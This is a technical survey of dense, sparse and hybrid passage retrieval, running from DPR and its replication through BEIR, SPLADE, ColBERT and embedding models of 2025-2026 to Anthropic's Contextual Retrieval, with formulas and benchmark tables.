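Dense retrieval tries to use learned vectors to get around vocabulary mismatch. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) persuaded many researchers that such vectors could replace BM25 for answering factual questions from Wikipedia. One of their examples is the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which a Wikipedia passage answers by naming the actor who played "the villain Sauron". BM25 can match "lord" and "rings", but it can't match "bad guy" to "villain".

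Researchers had been searching with dense vectors since latent semantic analysis, usually with worse results than BM25. Many believed that training a good dense retriever would take a huge number of labeled questions. In 2019, ORQA beat BM25 at this task, but only after an extra, computationally intensive round of training in which it learned to match sentences with the passages they came from. Karpukhin and colleagues left out that round and trained DPR on pairs of questions and passages.

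### Two encoders

DPR is a dual encoder, which means that one neural network embeds questions and another embeds passages. Both start as copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with 110 million parameters each. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text, and DPR uses the network's output at that marker, a list of 768 numbers, as the embedding. The score is the inner product of the two embeddings:

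$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p)$$

The two networks encode questions and passages separately, so DPR can embed all 21 million Wikipedia passages in advance. But the same fixed-length vector then has to represent a passage for every possible question, and it can encode only a limited number of distinctions. DPR also puts the article's title before each 100-word passage, which should help when the passage refers to its subject only as "he" or "the city".

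### Contrastive training

BERT's original training did not teach it to place a question near its answer. DPR learns this from examples that consist of a question $q$, a relevant passage $p^+$ (the positive) and $n$ irrelevant passages $p^-_j$ (the negatives). Training adjusts both networks to reduce the following loss:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

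The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the positive passage out of all the passages in the example. The loss is near zero when the positive scores far above every negative. The training is called contrastive because the loss depends only on the differences between scores.

For the customer whose program forgets its settings, suppose the right article, on preferences, scores 5, while an article on invoices scores 1 and one on shipping scores 0. The probability of the right article is 148.4 / 152.1 = 0.976 and the loss is 0.025, so the model learns almost nothing from this example. If we add an article about changing the settings before a restart, with a score of 5.5, the probability of the right article falls to 0.374 and the loss rises to 0.98. Training pushes each negative's score down in proportion to its probability, which is 62% for the new article and under 1% for the one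 on invoices.

Negatives that resemble the right answer, like the article on changing settings, are called hard negatives. For each training question, DPR uses the highest-ranked BM25 result that does not contain the answer. Such a passage shares many words with the question but is still wrong, so a dense retriever needs to avoid returning it.

Easy negatives take almost no extra computation. DPR trains on batches of 128 questions, each with its own positive passage, and uses the other 127 positives as negatives for each question. A single matrix multiplication gives all 128 × 128 scores, with the correct pairs on the diagonal. DPR also shares the BM25 negatives across the batch, which adds another 128 per question.

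Karpukhin and colleagues compared these choices on Natural Questions. They measured top-k accuracy, the percentage of questions for which at least one of the first k passages contains the answer.

| Negatives for each question | Top-5 | Top-20 | Top-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 positives of other questions, from the whole training set | 42.6 | 63.1 | 78.3 |
| 7 positives of other questions, from the same batch | 51.1 | 69.1 | 80.8 |
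| 127 positives of other questions, from the same batch | 55.8 | 73.0 | 83.1 |
| The same 127 and 128 BM25 negatives | 65.8 | 78.0 | 84.9 |

The BM25 negatives added ten points at top-5 but fewer than two at top-100, so they mainly helped the model order passages that were already close. In smaller batches, a second BM25 negative per question did not improve accuracy further. On their own, without sharing within the batch, seven BM25 negatives gave a top-100 accuracy of 74.8%, below the 77.8% for seven random passages.

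Some hard negatives are actually relevant passages that nobody labeled. *RocketQA* (2020) points out that annotators check only the top results of some search system, so they miss relevant passages. Training then penalizes the model for retrieving them.

BM25 also supplied many of the positive passages. Three of the five datasets in the study came with answers but no usable passages, so Karpukhin and colleagues took the highest-ranked BM25 result that contained the answer, and dropped the question if none of the top 100 did. On Natural Questions, where they could check the effect, this shortcut lowered accuracy by about one point. DPR also needed less training data than people had expected, beating BM25 on that dataset with only 1,000 training questions.

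### Searching 21 million vectors

DPR searches its passage vectors with an approximate nearest-neighbor method called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), from Facebook's FAISS library. Comparing a question with every passage would take 21 million × 768, or about 16 billion, multiplications. An inverted index is little help because a dense vector has a nonzero value in nearly every position.

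HNSW links each vector to some of its near neighbors in a large graph. Smaller graphs above it contain only a sample of the vectors. A search begins in the smallest graph and keeps moving to the neighbor closest to the question. When no neighbor is closer than the current vector, it drops to the next graph. In the full graph, it keeps a list of the best candidates so far and explores their neighbors until it stops finding better ones.

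The search examines a tiny part of the collection, so it can miss a vector that is close to the question but poorly connected to the region it explored. A longer candidate list reduces this risk but takes more time, and more links per vector also reduce it but take more memory. DPR used fairly generous settings of 128 candidates and 512 links. A small collection doesn't need the approximation. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (Cirillo, Desiato and colleagues, 2026) searched its collections of up to 5,000 passages exhaustively, and its software switches to HNSW only at 100,000.

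Memory is the bigger constraint. At four bytes per number, the Wikipedia vectors take up 65 GB, and 512 links per vector add at least 43 GB. Lewis and colleagues needed about 100 GB for their index of the same passages and later compressed it to 36 GB.

Building the index is slow too. Karpukhin and colleagues spent 8.8 hours computing the embeddings on eight GPUs and another 8.5 hours building the graph, while a BM25 index in Lucene took about half an hour. Once built, the dense index answered 995 questions per second, compared with 23.7 per processor thread for Lucene. This comparison favors DPR because it counts only one Lucene thread and Lucene was reading its index from files. Forty threads at the same rate would answer 948 questions per second.

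### DPR against BM25 on five datasets

People asked or wrote the questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQuestions and CuratedTREC without a particular passage in front of them. For SQuAD, annotators read a Wikipedia paragraph and then wrote questions about it. Karpukhin and colleagues trained a separate version of DPR on each dataset and another on the first four combined. Each cell gives top-20 and then top-100 accuracy, in percent.

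| Dataset | BM25 | DPR trained on this dataset | DPR trained on the four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 59.1 / 73.7 | 78.4 / 85.4 | 79.4 / 86.0 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 / 76.7 | 79.4 / 85.0 | 78.8 / 84.7 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 / 71.1 | 73.2 / 81.4 | 75.0 / 82.9 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 / 84.1 | 79.8 / 89.1 | 89.1 / 93.9 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 / 80.0 | 63.2 / 77.2 | 51.6 / 67.6 |

Better retrieval also led to better answers. When both retrievers supplied passages to the same kind of answer-extracting model, exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 32.6% with BM25 to 41.5% with DPR. On SQuAD it fell from 38.1% to 29.8%, even with the version of DPR trained on SQuAD.

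Karpukhin and colleagues offer two explanations for the SQuAD result. The annotators could see the passage and reused its words, which favors BM25. The questions also come from only about 500 articles, which makes them a badly skewed sample of Wikipedia for training. Better training can at least partly overcome the second problem, even with heavy word overlap. Later the same year, *Neural Passage Retrieval with Improved Negative Contrast* (2020) reported a dense retriever that beat both BM25 and DPR on SQuAD, and beat the combination of the two by 2.5 points at top-10.

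### The replication

In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) ran the published DPR models with their own search software. Their DPR scores were within half a point of the originals, but their BM25 scores were higher by an average of nearly seven points at top-20 and nearly five at top-100. They could not find out why because the code for the original BM25 runs was never released. Differences in tokenization and stemming are plausible causes.

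Ma and colleagues also combined the retrievers by adding a weighted BM25 score to DPR's score. These are their top-20 results, with the version of DPR trained on four datasets:

| Dataset | BM25 | Change from the original BM25 | DPR | DPR and BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 62.9 | +3.8 | 79.5 | 82.6 |
| TriviaQA | 76.4 | +9.5 | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| WebQuestions | 62.4 | +7.4 | 75.0 | 77.1 |
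| CuratedTREC | 80.7 | +9.8 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| SQuAD | 71.1 | +2.3 | 52.0 | 75.1 |

DPR still beat BM25 on the same four datasets, but its lead on TriviaQA shrank from 12 points to 2.5, which makes the case for replacing BM25 much weaker.

The original study found little benefit in combining BM25 with DPR, and the combination often scored below DPR alone. In the replication, the combination beat the better of the two retrievers on every dataset, by about three points on average, and every gain was statistically significant except the one for CuratedTREC at top-20. Even on SQuAD, where DPR scored 19 points below BM25, adding it to BM25 gained four points. The two methods find very different passages. On Natural Questions, their top-20 lists shared only about two.

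### DPR in the first RAG system

Lewis and colleagues used DPR as the retriever in the original RAG system and trained it further together with the generator, a model called BART. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a weighted average over the retrieved passages $z$:

$$P(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z),\qquad P(z\mid x)\propto e^{\text{sim}(x,z)}$$

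Training raises the probability of the correct answer, and it can do this by raising the scores of passages from which BART is likely to produce that answer. The retriever therefore improves without anyone labeling passages. Lewis and colleagues trained only the question encoder, because changing the passage encoder would have made the whole index out of date. They got strong results with the passage encoder unchanged.

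They then replaced DPR with BM25. On Natural Questions, the system answered 31.8% of the development questions correctly with BM25, 41.2% with DPR as published, and 44.0% after the question encoder had been trained further. Most of the advantage over BM25 therefore came from the published DPR, which, unlike BM25, had already been trained on Natural Questions. The pattern was the same on TriviaQA, where the scores were 44.1%, 52.1% and 55.8% respectively.

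On FEVER, where the system has to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither, accuracy was higher with BM25 (75.1%) than with the fully trained retriever (74.5%). Lewis and colleagues suggest that word matching suits FEVER's claims because they center on named people and things. Joint training also failed on some tasks. In early trials on story generation, the retriever began to return the same documents for every input, and the generator learned to ignore them.

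### Embedding models in 2025 and 2026

DPR became "the de facto index for RAG models", according to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025). It is now mainly of historical interest, although current models still use dual encoders, contrastive training and hard negatives. Qwen3-Embedding, which Zhang, Li and colleagues built at Alibaba (*Qwen3 Embedding*, 2025), is a good example of what has changed since DPR.

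Qwen3-Embedding starts from a large language model instead of BERT, comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and accepts texts of up to 32,000 tokens. In this kind of language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last position has access to the whole text. Zhang and colleagues therefore add an end marker to the text and use the model's output there. Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction, so that every token can draw on the whole text, and averages the outputs at all positions.

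The user can also tell the model what counts as a match. Someone searching for a software error might want an article that solves it or earlier questions about the same error, and a written instruction before the query can specify which. Qwen3-Embedding adds the instruction only to the query, so a single index of documents can serve several tasks. Other models use a short label on both queries and documents. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Embed needs "query:" or "passage:" before each text, as *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) explains, and a developer who forgets the labels gives the model a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

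Most of the training data is now synthetic. DPR was trained on at most 59,000 Natural Questions examples, while Zhang and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write about 150 million text pairs. To produce a search query, the model first read a passage and chose a type of question, a difficulty and, from five candidates, a character who might be interested in the passage. It then wrote the query from that character's point of view, in a specified language and length. Zhang and colleagues trained their embedding model first on all the pairs, then on about 7 million labeled examples and 12 million of the synthetic ones.

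The smallest model averaged 64.3 on a large set of multilingual tasks with the full procedure, 61.2 without synthetic data and 58.5 with synthetic data alone. The labeled examples therefore contributed more than the synthetic ones, despite being far fewer. Zhang and colleagues selected the 12 million pairs by keeping those whose embeddings already had a cosine similarity above 0.7, which probably removed some of the difficult rewordings that a dense retriever most needs to learn.

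The loss has changed less. Qwen3-Embedding's loss also compares queries with each other and documents with each other, and it excludes any in-batch negative that scores more than 0.1 above the positive. Such a passage is probably relevant but unlabeled, which is the problem *RocketQA* described.

Larger models tend to produce longer vectors, which makes the memory problem worse. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model outputs 4,096 numbers per passage, so DPR's 21 million passages would take up 344 GB before any links. Many current models therefore produce vectors that can be cut short. Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, computes the loss on the full vector and again on shorter pieces from its beginning, which forces the most useful information into the first positions. EmbeddingGemma 2's 768 numbers can be cut to 512, 256 or 128 this way. *Balancing hierarchical representation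 and quantization* (2026) found that shortening works well together with storing each number in one byte instead of four, and the savings multiply. At 256 one-byte numbers per passage, the 344 GB would shrink to 5.4 GB, with some loss of accuracy.

Small models increasingly learn from the embeddings of large ones, a technique called distillation. EmbeddingGemma 2, which uses 271 million parameters for text, learned partly from Google's larger Gemini Embedding 2. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) learned from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and scores 71.7 on a standard set of English tasks, compared with 70.7 for the similarly sized Qwen3 model.

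The newest model comparable to Qwen3-Embedding is Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Embed, which comes in sizes of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Oldridge (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, reports that the family had the best results on RTEB, a retrieval benchmark, at the end of November 2026. It can embed images of document pages as well as text. Adding this feature made Alibaba's equivalent somewhat less accurate on text. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) gives a multilingual text score of 67.9 for the 8-billion-parameter version, compared with 70.6 for the text-only model. Nemotron 3.5 Embed produces the same text embeddings as its predecessor, so existing text indexes remain usable. Normally, vectors from different models are incompatible, and changing models means embedding the whole collection again.

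Benchmark scores like these are hard to interpret when the training data is secret. Xie (2026) notes in *OpenEmbed* that leading companies release at most the finished model. Xie publishes a competing family of models along with its 51 million training pairs, so outsiders can check how closely a benchmark resembles the training data.

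## BEIR and EntityQuestions: retrieval outside the training data

DPR beat BM25 mostly on questions from datasets it had trained on. The software company with the support articles probably has no labeled questions, so it has to use a model that someone else trained on other text. Researchers call this condition zero-shot. In 2021 two groups tested retrievers this way, and BM25 did much better than the DPR results had suggested.

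### The BEIR benchmark

*BEIR* (Thakur et al., 2021) combines 18 English datasets covering nine kinds of search. Each dataset has between 3,600 and 15 million documents, and the average query length ranges from 3 words to more than 190 across datasets. Models must not be trained on any of the 18.

Most of the neural models were trained on MS MARCO's web queries. ANCE and TAS-B are dense dual encoders like DPR, but better trained. SPARTA is a learned sparse retriever, and ColBERT is a multi-vector one. The last system takes BM25's top 100 results and reranks them with a small cross-encoder. The scores are nDCG@10.

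| Dataset | What the system must find | BM25 | DPR | ANCE | TAS-B | SPARTA | ColBERT | BM25 + reranker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC-COVID | COVID-19 papers | 0.656 | 0.332 | 0.654 | 0.481 | 0.538 | 0.677 | 0.757 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical papers | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.306 | 0.383 | 0.351 | 0.474 | 0.523 |
| NFCorpus | Medical texts | 0.325 | 0.189 | 0.237 | 0.319 | 0.301 | 0.305 | 0.350 |
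| Natural Questions | Wikipedia answers | 0.329 | 0.474 | 0.446 | 0.463 | 0.398 | 0.524 | 0.533 |
| HotpotQA | Evidence in two articles | 0.603 | 0.391 | 0.456 | 0.584 | 0.492 | 0.593 | 0.707 |
| FiQA | Answers about finance | 0.236 | 0.112 | 0.295 | 0.300 | 0.198 | 0.317 | 0.347 |
| Signal-1M | Tweets about a news story | 0.330 | 0.155 | 0.249 | 0.289 | 0.252 | 0.274 | 0.338 |
| TREC-NEWS | Background articles | 0.398 | 0.161 | 0.382 | 0.377 | 0.258 | 0.393 | 0.431 |
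| Robust04 | News articles | 0.408 | 0.252 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.276 | 0.391 | 0.475 |
| ArguAna | Counterarguments | 0.315 | 0.175 | 0.415 | 0.429 | 0.279 | 0.233 | 0.311 |
| Touché-2020 | Arguments on an issue | 0.367 | 0.131 | 0.240 | 0.162 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.271 |
| CQADupStack | Duplicate forum questions | 0.299 | 0.153 | 0.296 | 0.314 | 0.257 | 0.350 | 0.370 |
| Quora | Duplicate questions | 0.789 | 0.248 | 0.852 | 0.835 | 0.630 | 0.854 | 0.825 |
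| DBPedia | Wikipedia entities | 0.313 | 0.263 | 0.281 | 0.384 | 0.314 | 0.392 | 0.409 |
| SCIDOCS | Papers that a paper cites | 0.158 | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.145 | 0.166 |
| FEVER | Evidence on a claim | 0.753 | 0.562 | 0.669 | 0.700 | 0.596 | 0.771 | 0.819 |
| Climate-FEVER | Evidence on climate claims | 0.213 | 0.148 | 0.198 | 0.228 | 0.082 | 0.184 | 0.253 |
| SciFact | Evidence on scientific claims | 0.665 | 0.318 | 0.507 | 0.643 | 0.582 | 0.671 | 0.688 |
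| Average | | 0.423 | 0.237 | 0.389 | 0.415 | 0.339 | 0.431 | 0.476 |
| Wins over BM25 | | | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 16 |

DPR beat BM25 only on Natural Questions, which was in its training data. TAS-B, which was trained on MS MARCO, scored 0.408 there against BM25's 0.228, but did slightly worse than BM25 overall on the other datasets.

Thakur and colleagues attribute dense retrievers' poor results on some datasets to unfamiliar subject matter, as in BioASQ, and unfamiliar tasks, as in Touché-2020. They also found that TAS-B tends to retrieve very short documents, which they attribute to the loss function used in training. On Touché-2020, its top results had a median length of 14 words, too few to make much of an argument, compared with 89 for ANCE.

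BM25 with a reranker was the best system overall, but on a million documents it took 450 milliseconds per query with a GPU and about six seconds without one. BM25 alone took 20 milliseconds without a GPU.

### Missing relevance labels

Benchmarks can have the same labeling gaps that *RocketQA* pointed out in training data, and they count every unjudged document as irrelevant. If annotators judged only documents that word-matching systems had found, a dense retriever gets no credit for finding a relevant document with different wording.

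Thakur and colleagues tested this objection on TREC-COVID. They collected every unjudged document in each system's top ten and labeled 980 query-document pairs without knowing which system had retrieved each document.

| | BM25 | DPR | ANCE | TAS-B | ColBERT | BM25 + reranker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unjudged share of top ten | 6.4% | 30.6% | 14.4% | 31.8% | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| nDCG@10 with the original labels | 0.656 | 0.332 | 0.654 | 0.481 | 0.677 | 0.757 |
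| nDCG@10 with the added labels | 0.668 | 0.445 | 0.735 | 0.555 | 0.735 | 0.760 |

The objection is largely right. Correcting the judgments on TREC-COVID moved ANCE from a tie with BM25 to a lead of nearly seven points, even though many systems had supplied documents for the original judgments. The problem is probably worse on BioASQ and Signal-1M, because their creators found candidates mainly by matching words. Across all 18 datasets, ANCE trails BM25 by 3.4 points and TAS-B trails it by less than one, so a correction half as large as the one on TREC-COVID would put both ahead.

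Some datasets need little or no such correction. The labels in SCIDOCS, for instance, come from citations, and BM25 still beats the dense models there. Missing labels can't account for DPR's poor results, or for the 11 points by which TAS-B still trailed BM25 on TREC-COVID after the correction. BEIR is good evidence that dense models in 2021 lost most of their advantage outside their training data, but weak evidence that BM25 was better than the best of them.

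### Simple questions about obscure names

The second test doesn't depend on annotators at all. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, took facts from the database Wikidata and turned them into questions with 24 templates, such as "Where was [E] born?", where E is a person, place, company or work. They used up to 1,000 facts per template and searched Wikipedia. A passage counted as correct if it contained the answer. These are top-20 accuracies in percent:

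| Question | DPR trained on Natural Questions | DPR trained on four datasets | BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is [E] married to? | 35.6 | 48.1 | 89.7 |
| Who is [E]'s child? | 19.2 | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Where was [E] born? | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
| What is the capital of [E]? | 77.3 | 78.9 | 90.6 |
| Who is the author of [E]? | 75.7 | 77.8 | 73.0 |
| Average of all 24 | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |

On Natural Questions itself, the same DPR models had been well ahead of BM25.

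For "Where was Arve Furset born?", DPR's top three results were about Gard Agdi (a figure from Norse legend), a queen called Yrsa, and a sailor known as Arvid Noe. It seems to have matched the name's Scandinavian look rather than the specific name. For a question about the television series *Veep*, it returned a passage about a comic-strip alien called Beep the Meep. BM25 handles the Furset question easily because "Furset" occurs in very few passages.

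To test whether rarity was responsible, Sciavolino and colleagues sorted entities into eight groups by how many Wikipedia links point to them. DPR did well on the most common entities and rapidly worse on rarer ones, while BM25's accuracy depended much less on rarity. DPR also did better on entities that had appeared in its training questions than on random ones of similar frequency.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. Further training on birthplace questions raised DPR's accuracy on that template from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25, even though no word from the training facts appeared in the test facts. Training on "What is the birthplace of [E]?" worked just as well. DPR can therefore handle a name it has never seen if it has been trained on that kind of question.

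Most of this improvement came from the passage encoder. Training it alone gave 72.8%, compared with 45.4% for training the question encoder alone. The original embeddings of birthplace passages were bunched together, so no question vector could separate them well. This weakens the case for adapting only the question encoder, as Lewis and colleagues did to avoid rebuilding the index.

Extra training on birthplaces also lowered the model's score on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%, and the model still averaged only 56.2% over the 24 templates.

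The templates favor BM25 in one respect, because every question contains the entity's full name. Word matching would help less if someone misspelled the name or described the entity without naming it. But people do ask company chatbots about products and customers by name, and most of those names are rare in any public training set.

### SPLADE

BM25 fails when a query and a document use different words, and a dense model can fail to match a particular name. Several researchers therefore tried keeping scores for individual words and using a neural network to add related words. A simple version, docT5query, uses a model to generate likely queries for each document and appends them to the text before BM25 indexes it. Its average score on BEIR was 0.434, slightly above BM25's.

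Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2021), in *SPLADE*, built the expansion into the retriever. BERT originally learned to fill in blanks, so at every position in a text it can score each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary by how well it would fit there. If $w_{ij}$ is the score of vocabulary entry $j$ at position $i$, SPLADE gives that entry the weight

$$w_j=\sum_i \log\left(1+\max(0,\,w_{ij})\right)$$

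Negative scores become zero, and the logarithm keeps one high score from dominating, much as saturation does in BM25. For the sentence "Preferences do not persist across sessions", if "settings" scores 1.5 at "preferences", 0.4 at "persist" and below zero elsewhere (the numbers are invented), its weight is log 2.5 + log 1.4 = 1.25. The sentence now matches a query about settings, even though it does not contain that word. SPLADE processes the query in the same way and takes the inner product of the two vectors.

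Training uses the same contrastive loss as DPR, plus a penalty that keeps the vectors sparse. For a batch of $N$ documents, the penalty is

$$\sum_j\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_j^{(d_i)}\right)^2$$

An entry with an average weight of 2 adds 4 to the penalty, while two entries that each have an average weight of 1 add 2 in total. Training therefore pushes hardest against entries with high weights in many documents, which would slow down an inverted index.

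In one passage about correcting bow legs, SPLADE added "leg", "bones", "problem" and "treatment". It also added "arrow", presumably from the other meaning of "bow". On MS MARCO its MRR@10 was 0.322, compared with 0.184 for BM25 and 0.330 for ANCE. (MRR@10 is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, with zero if none is in the top ten.)

*Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025) describes later versions of SPLADE, which take the largest score over all positions instead of the sum and learn to reproduce a cross-encoder's scores. The words SPLADE adds to a text matter a great deal outside the training domain. When *SPRINT* (2023) removed them from SPLADE v2, the model scored below uniCOIL, a simpler model that only reweights words already in the text, on six of eight BEIR datasets.

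SPLADE's small vocabulary is a weakness for rare names, because the model has to split a name like "Furset" into fragments that also occur in other words.

### ColBERT

*ColBERT* (Khattab and Zaharia, 2020) keeps one vector for every token of a document rather than one for the whole text. As in DPR, BERT encodes the query and the document separately. Each vector depends on its token's context and is shrunk and scaled to length 1. ColBERT drops the vectors for punctuation and pads short queries with blank tokens, whose vectors can act as extra search terms.

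To score a document, ColBERT compares each query vector $q_i$ with every document vector $d_j$, keeps the best match and adds up the results:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_i \max_j\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

Suppose the best match in the sentence above for the query word "forgets" is "persist", with a similarity of 0.55, and the best match for "settings" is "preferences", with 0.75. The score is the sum of these similarities, 1.30. A name in the query gets its own term in this sum, so a document about somebody else scores lower on that term, however well the rest matches.

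ColBERT needs far more storage than BM25, about 900 GB compared with 18 GB for BioASQ's 15 million documents. Santhanam, Khattab and colleagues (2021), in *ColBERTv2*, noticed that ColBERT's vectors form tight clusters, roughly one for each sense of a word. For each vector, they stored the number of the nearest cluster center in four bytes and the difference from it in one or two bits per dimension. This cut each vector from 256 bytes to 20 or 36 with little loss of quality. They also trained the model on a cross-encoder's scores, and it had the best results on 22 of 28 tests outside its training domain.

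Santhanam and colleagues criticize BEIR for including many tasks that aren't really search, such as predicting citations or finding counterarguments. Their benchmark, LoTTE, uses practical questions on less popular topics, with answers from StackExchange.

### Scores in 2026

Dense models now have a clear lead over BM25 on BEIR. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev, 2026) compares 33 retrievers under nearly identical conditions, without tuning any of them to a dataset. The BEIR column shows average nDCG@10 across 14 BEIR datasets. The LoTTE column shows the share of queries with a relevant result in the top five.

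| Retriever | Type | BEIR | LoTTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | Lexical | 0.427 | 0.477 |
| TAS-B | Dense | 0.427 | 0.572 |
| ColBERTv2 | Multi-vector | 0.490 | 0.675 |
| SPLADE-v3 | Learned sparse | 0.508 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | Dense | 0.529 | 0.689 |
| EmbeddingGemma, first version | Dense | 0.560 | 0.774 |
| GTE-large v1.5 | Dense | 0.587 | 0.794 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | Dense | 0.612 | 0.876 |

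The newest models, such as Nemotron 3.5 Embed, are missing because Velev included only retrievers with more than 100 citations. The gap to BM25 would probably be larger if they were included. BM25 was the fastest of the 33 retrievers, averaging 28 milliseconds per query. On a machine with four high-end GPUs, NV-Embed-v2 took 159 milliseconds on BEIR and GTE-large only 37.

Published scores can be higher than those a user would get. Velev gave each instruction-following model one prompt for all datasets, while developers often write a separate prompt for each dataset. In Velev's tests, NV-Embed-v2 scored 2.7 points below its published BEIR score, and KaLM-Embedding scored nine points below its own.

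A more serious problem is that many of these models are no longer zero-shot. Seven of BEIR's 18 datasets have public training sets, and Nvidia used several of them, including HotpotQA, FEVER and FiQA, to train NV-Embed-v2. Velev's copy of an older model, RetroMAE, had also been trained on BEIR datasets. Their scores are therefore less reliable evidence of how they would do on a company's own documents.

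SPLADE allows a cleaner comparison. *Approximate Cluster-Based Sparse Document Retrieval with Segmented Maximum Term Weights* (2024) reports an average of 0.501 on 13 BEIR datasets for a SPLADE model trained on MS MARCO alone. BM25 averages 0.440 on the same 13 in Thakur and colleagues' results, and it beats SPLADE only on Touché-2020 and SCIDOCS. So a neural retriever can lead BM25 by about six points without training on the test domains. It is unclear how much of NV-Embed-v2's 18-point lead would remain if it were trained under the same restriction. The missing labels probably still lower dense models' scores more than BM25's, which would understate the dense models' lead.

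### Queries that need reasoning

In most BEIR datasets, a relevant document has a similar meaning to the query. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,384 queries for which this often isn't true. For example, a programmer describes a task and needs the manual page for the right syntax, or a student needs a solved problem that uses the same theorem as their own. In seven of BRIGHT's 12 datasets, the queries are StackExchange posts, and the relevant documents are passages from web pages that good answers linked to.

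On the BRIGHT benchmark, BM25 had an average nDCG@10 of 0.145 and came 11th of 13 retrievers. The best, a 7.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored only 0.225. SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which led a standard leaderboard at the time, scored 0.590 on BEIR and 0.183 on BRIGHT. But BM25 beat nine of the 12 embedding models on Stack Overflow posts, probably because the posts contain function names and error messages.

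The ranking changed when GPT-4 first reasoned about each query in writing and the retrievers searched with that text. BM25, which can't do such reasoning itself, improved the most and became the best retriever, though it still scored below 0.30. Su and colleagues suggest that the embedding models hadn't trained on anything like these long, model-written queries, whereas BM25 simply had more words to match.

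Reranking was less reliable than on BEIR. A cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO lowered BM25's score from 0.143 to 0.083 when it reordered 100 results, so a reranker can also fail outside its training data.

These scores are from 2024, and developers have since trained retrievers specifically for such queries. *TongSearch-QR* (2025) instead trains a model to do the reasoning and uses BM25 for the search. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that searches the raw text repeatedly. On tests drawn from BRIGHT and BEIR, the agent averaged 0.685, which is 21.5 points above the best retriever.

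### Four Indian regulatory documents

Benchmark averages may be a poor guide to any particular collection. In *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Singh (2026) compared BM25 with five embedding models on four Indian government texts, with 200 questions per text. Singh tested each model with every combination of three text extraction methods and three chunking methods, giving 36 settings per model across the four texts, and measured the share of the required evidence found in the top ten chunks.

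| Embedding model | Settings in which it beat BM25 | Average difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E5-base | 86% | +0.036 |
| BGE-base | 81% | +0.029 |
| BGE-small | 72% | +0.024 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 50% | +0.003 |
| MPNet-base | 28% | −0.034 |

The better method also depended on the document. BM25 did better on the civil service leave rules, which are full of tables, and on the conduct rules. The embedding models did better on a large compilation of rules and on the Right to Information Act.

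Most of these differences are small. After correction for multiple comparisons, E5-base and BGE-base each had a significant win in only one of their 36 settings, and the other three models had none. Four documents are also too few to show that tables or legal prose determine which method does better. The embedding models were small and fairly old, so current ones might well win on all four texts.

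However, a language model wrote the questions from the passage that contained the answer. It may have reused the passage's wording, as SQuAD's annotators did, and this would help BM25 as it did on SQuAD.

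## Contextual Retrieval: combining BM25 with embeddings

A company that doesn't know whether BM25 or an embedding model will do better on its documents can run both and merge the results, which developers call hybrid retrieval. Anthropic published a detailed example, Contextual Retrieval, in September 2024. It is also meant to fix a problem that chunking causes for both retrievers.

### Adding a note to each chunk

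In an example from Anthropic, a user asks how fast ACME Corp's revenue grew in the second quarter of 2023, and the relevant chunk of a financial filing reads, "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." The chunk names neither the company nor the quarter, so BM25 can match only general words like "revenue", and the chunk's embedding will be close to those of similar sentences in many other filings.

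Contextual Retrieval uses a language model to supply the missing information. For each chunk, the indexing software gives Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, the chunk and the whole document, and prompts it to write a short note on the chunk's context that would help a search find the chunk. In the ACME example, the note includes the company's name, the quarter and the previous quarter's revenue. Notes are usually 50 to 100 tokens long. The software adds each note to the start of its chunk and builds both the BM25 index and the embedding index from the combined text.

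For each question, the software searches both indexes, merges the two rankings and removes duplicates. A reranker then selects 20 of the top 150 chunks.

An 8,000-token document split into 800-token chunks has to be sent with ten requests, one for each chunk, which would normally be expensive. Anthropic's service can store the document after the first request and charge much less for reusing it. With this discount, Anthropic estimated a one-time cost of $1.02 per million document tokens.

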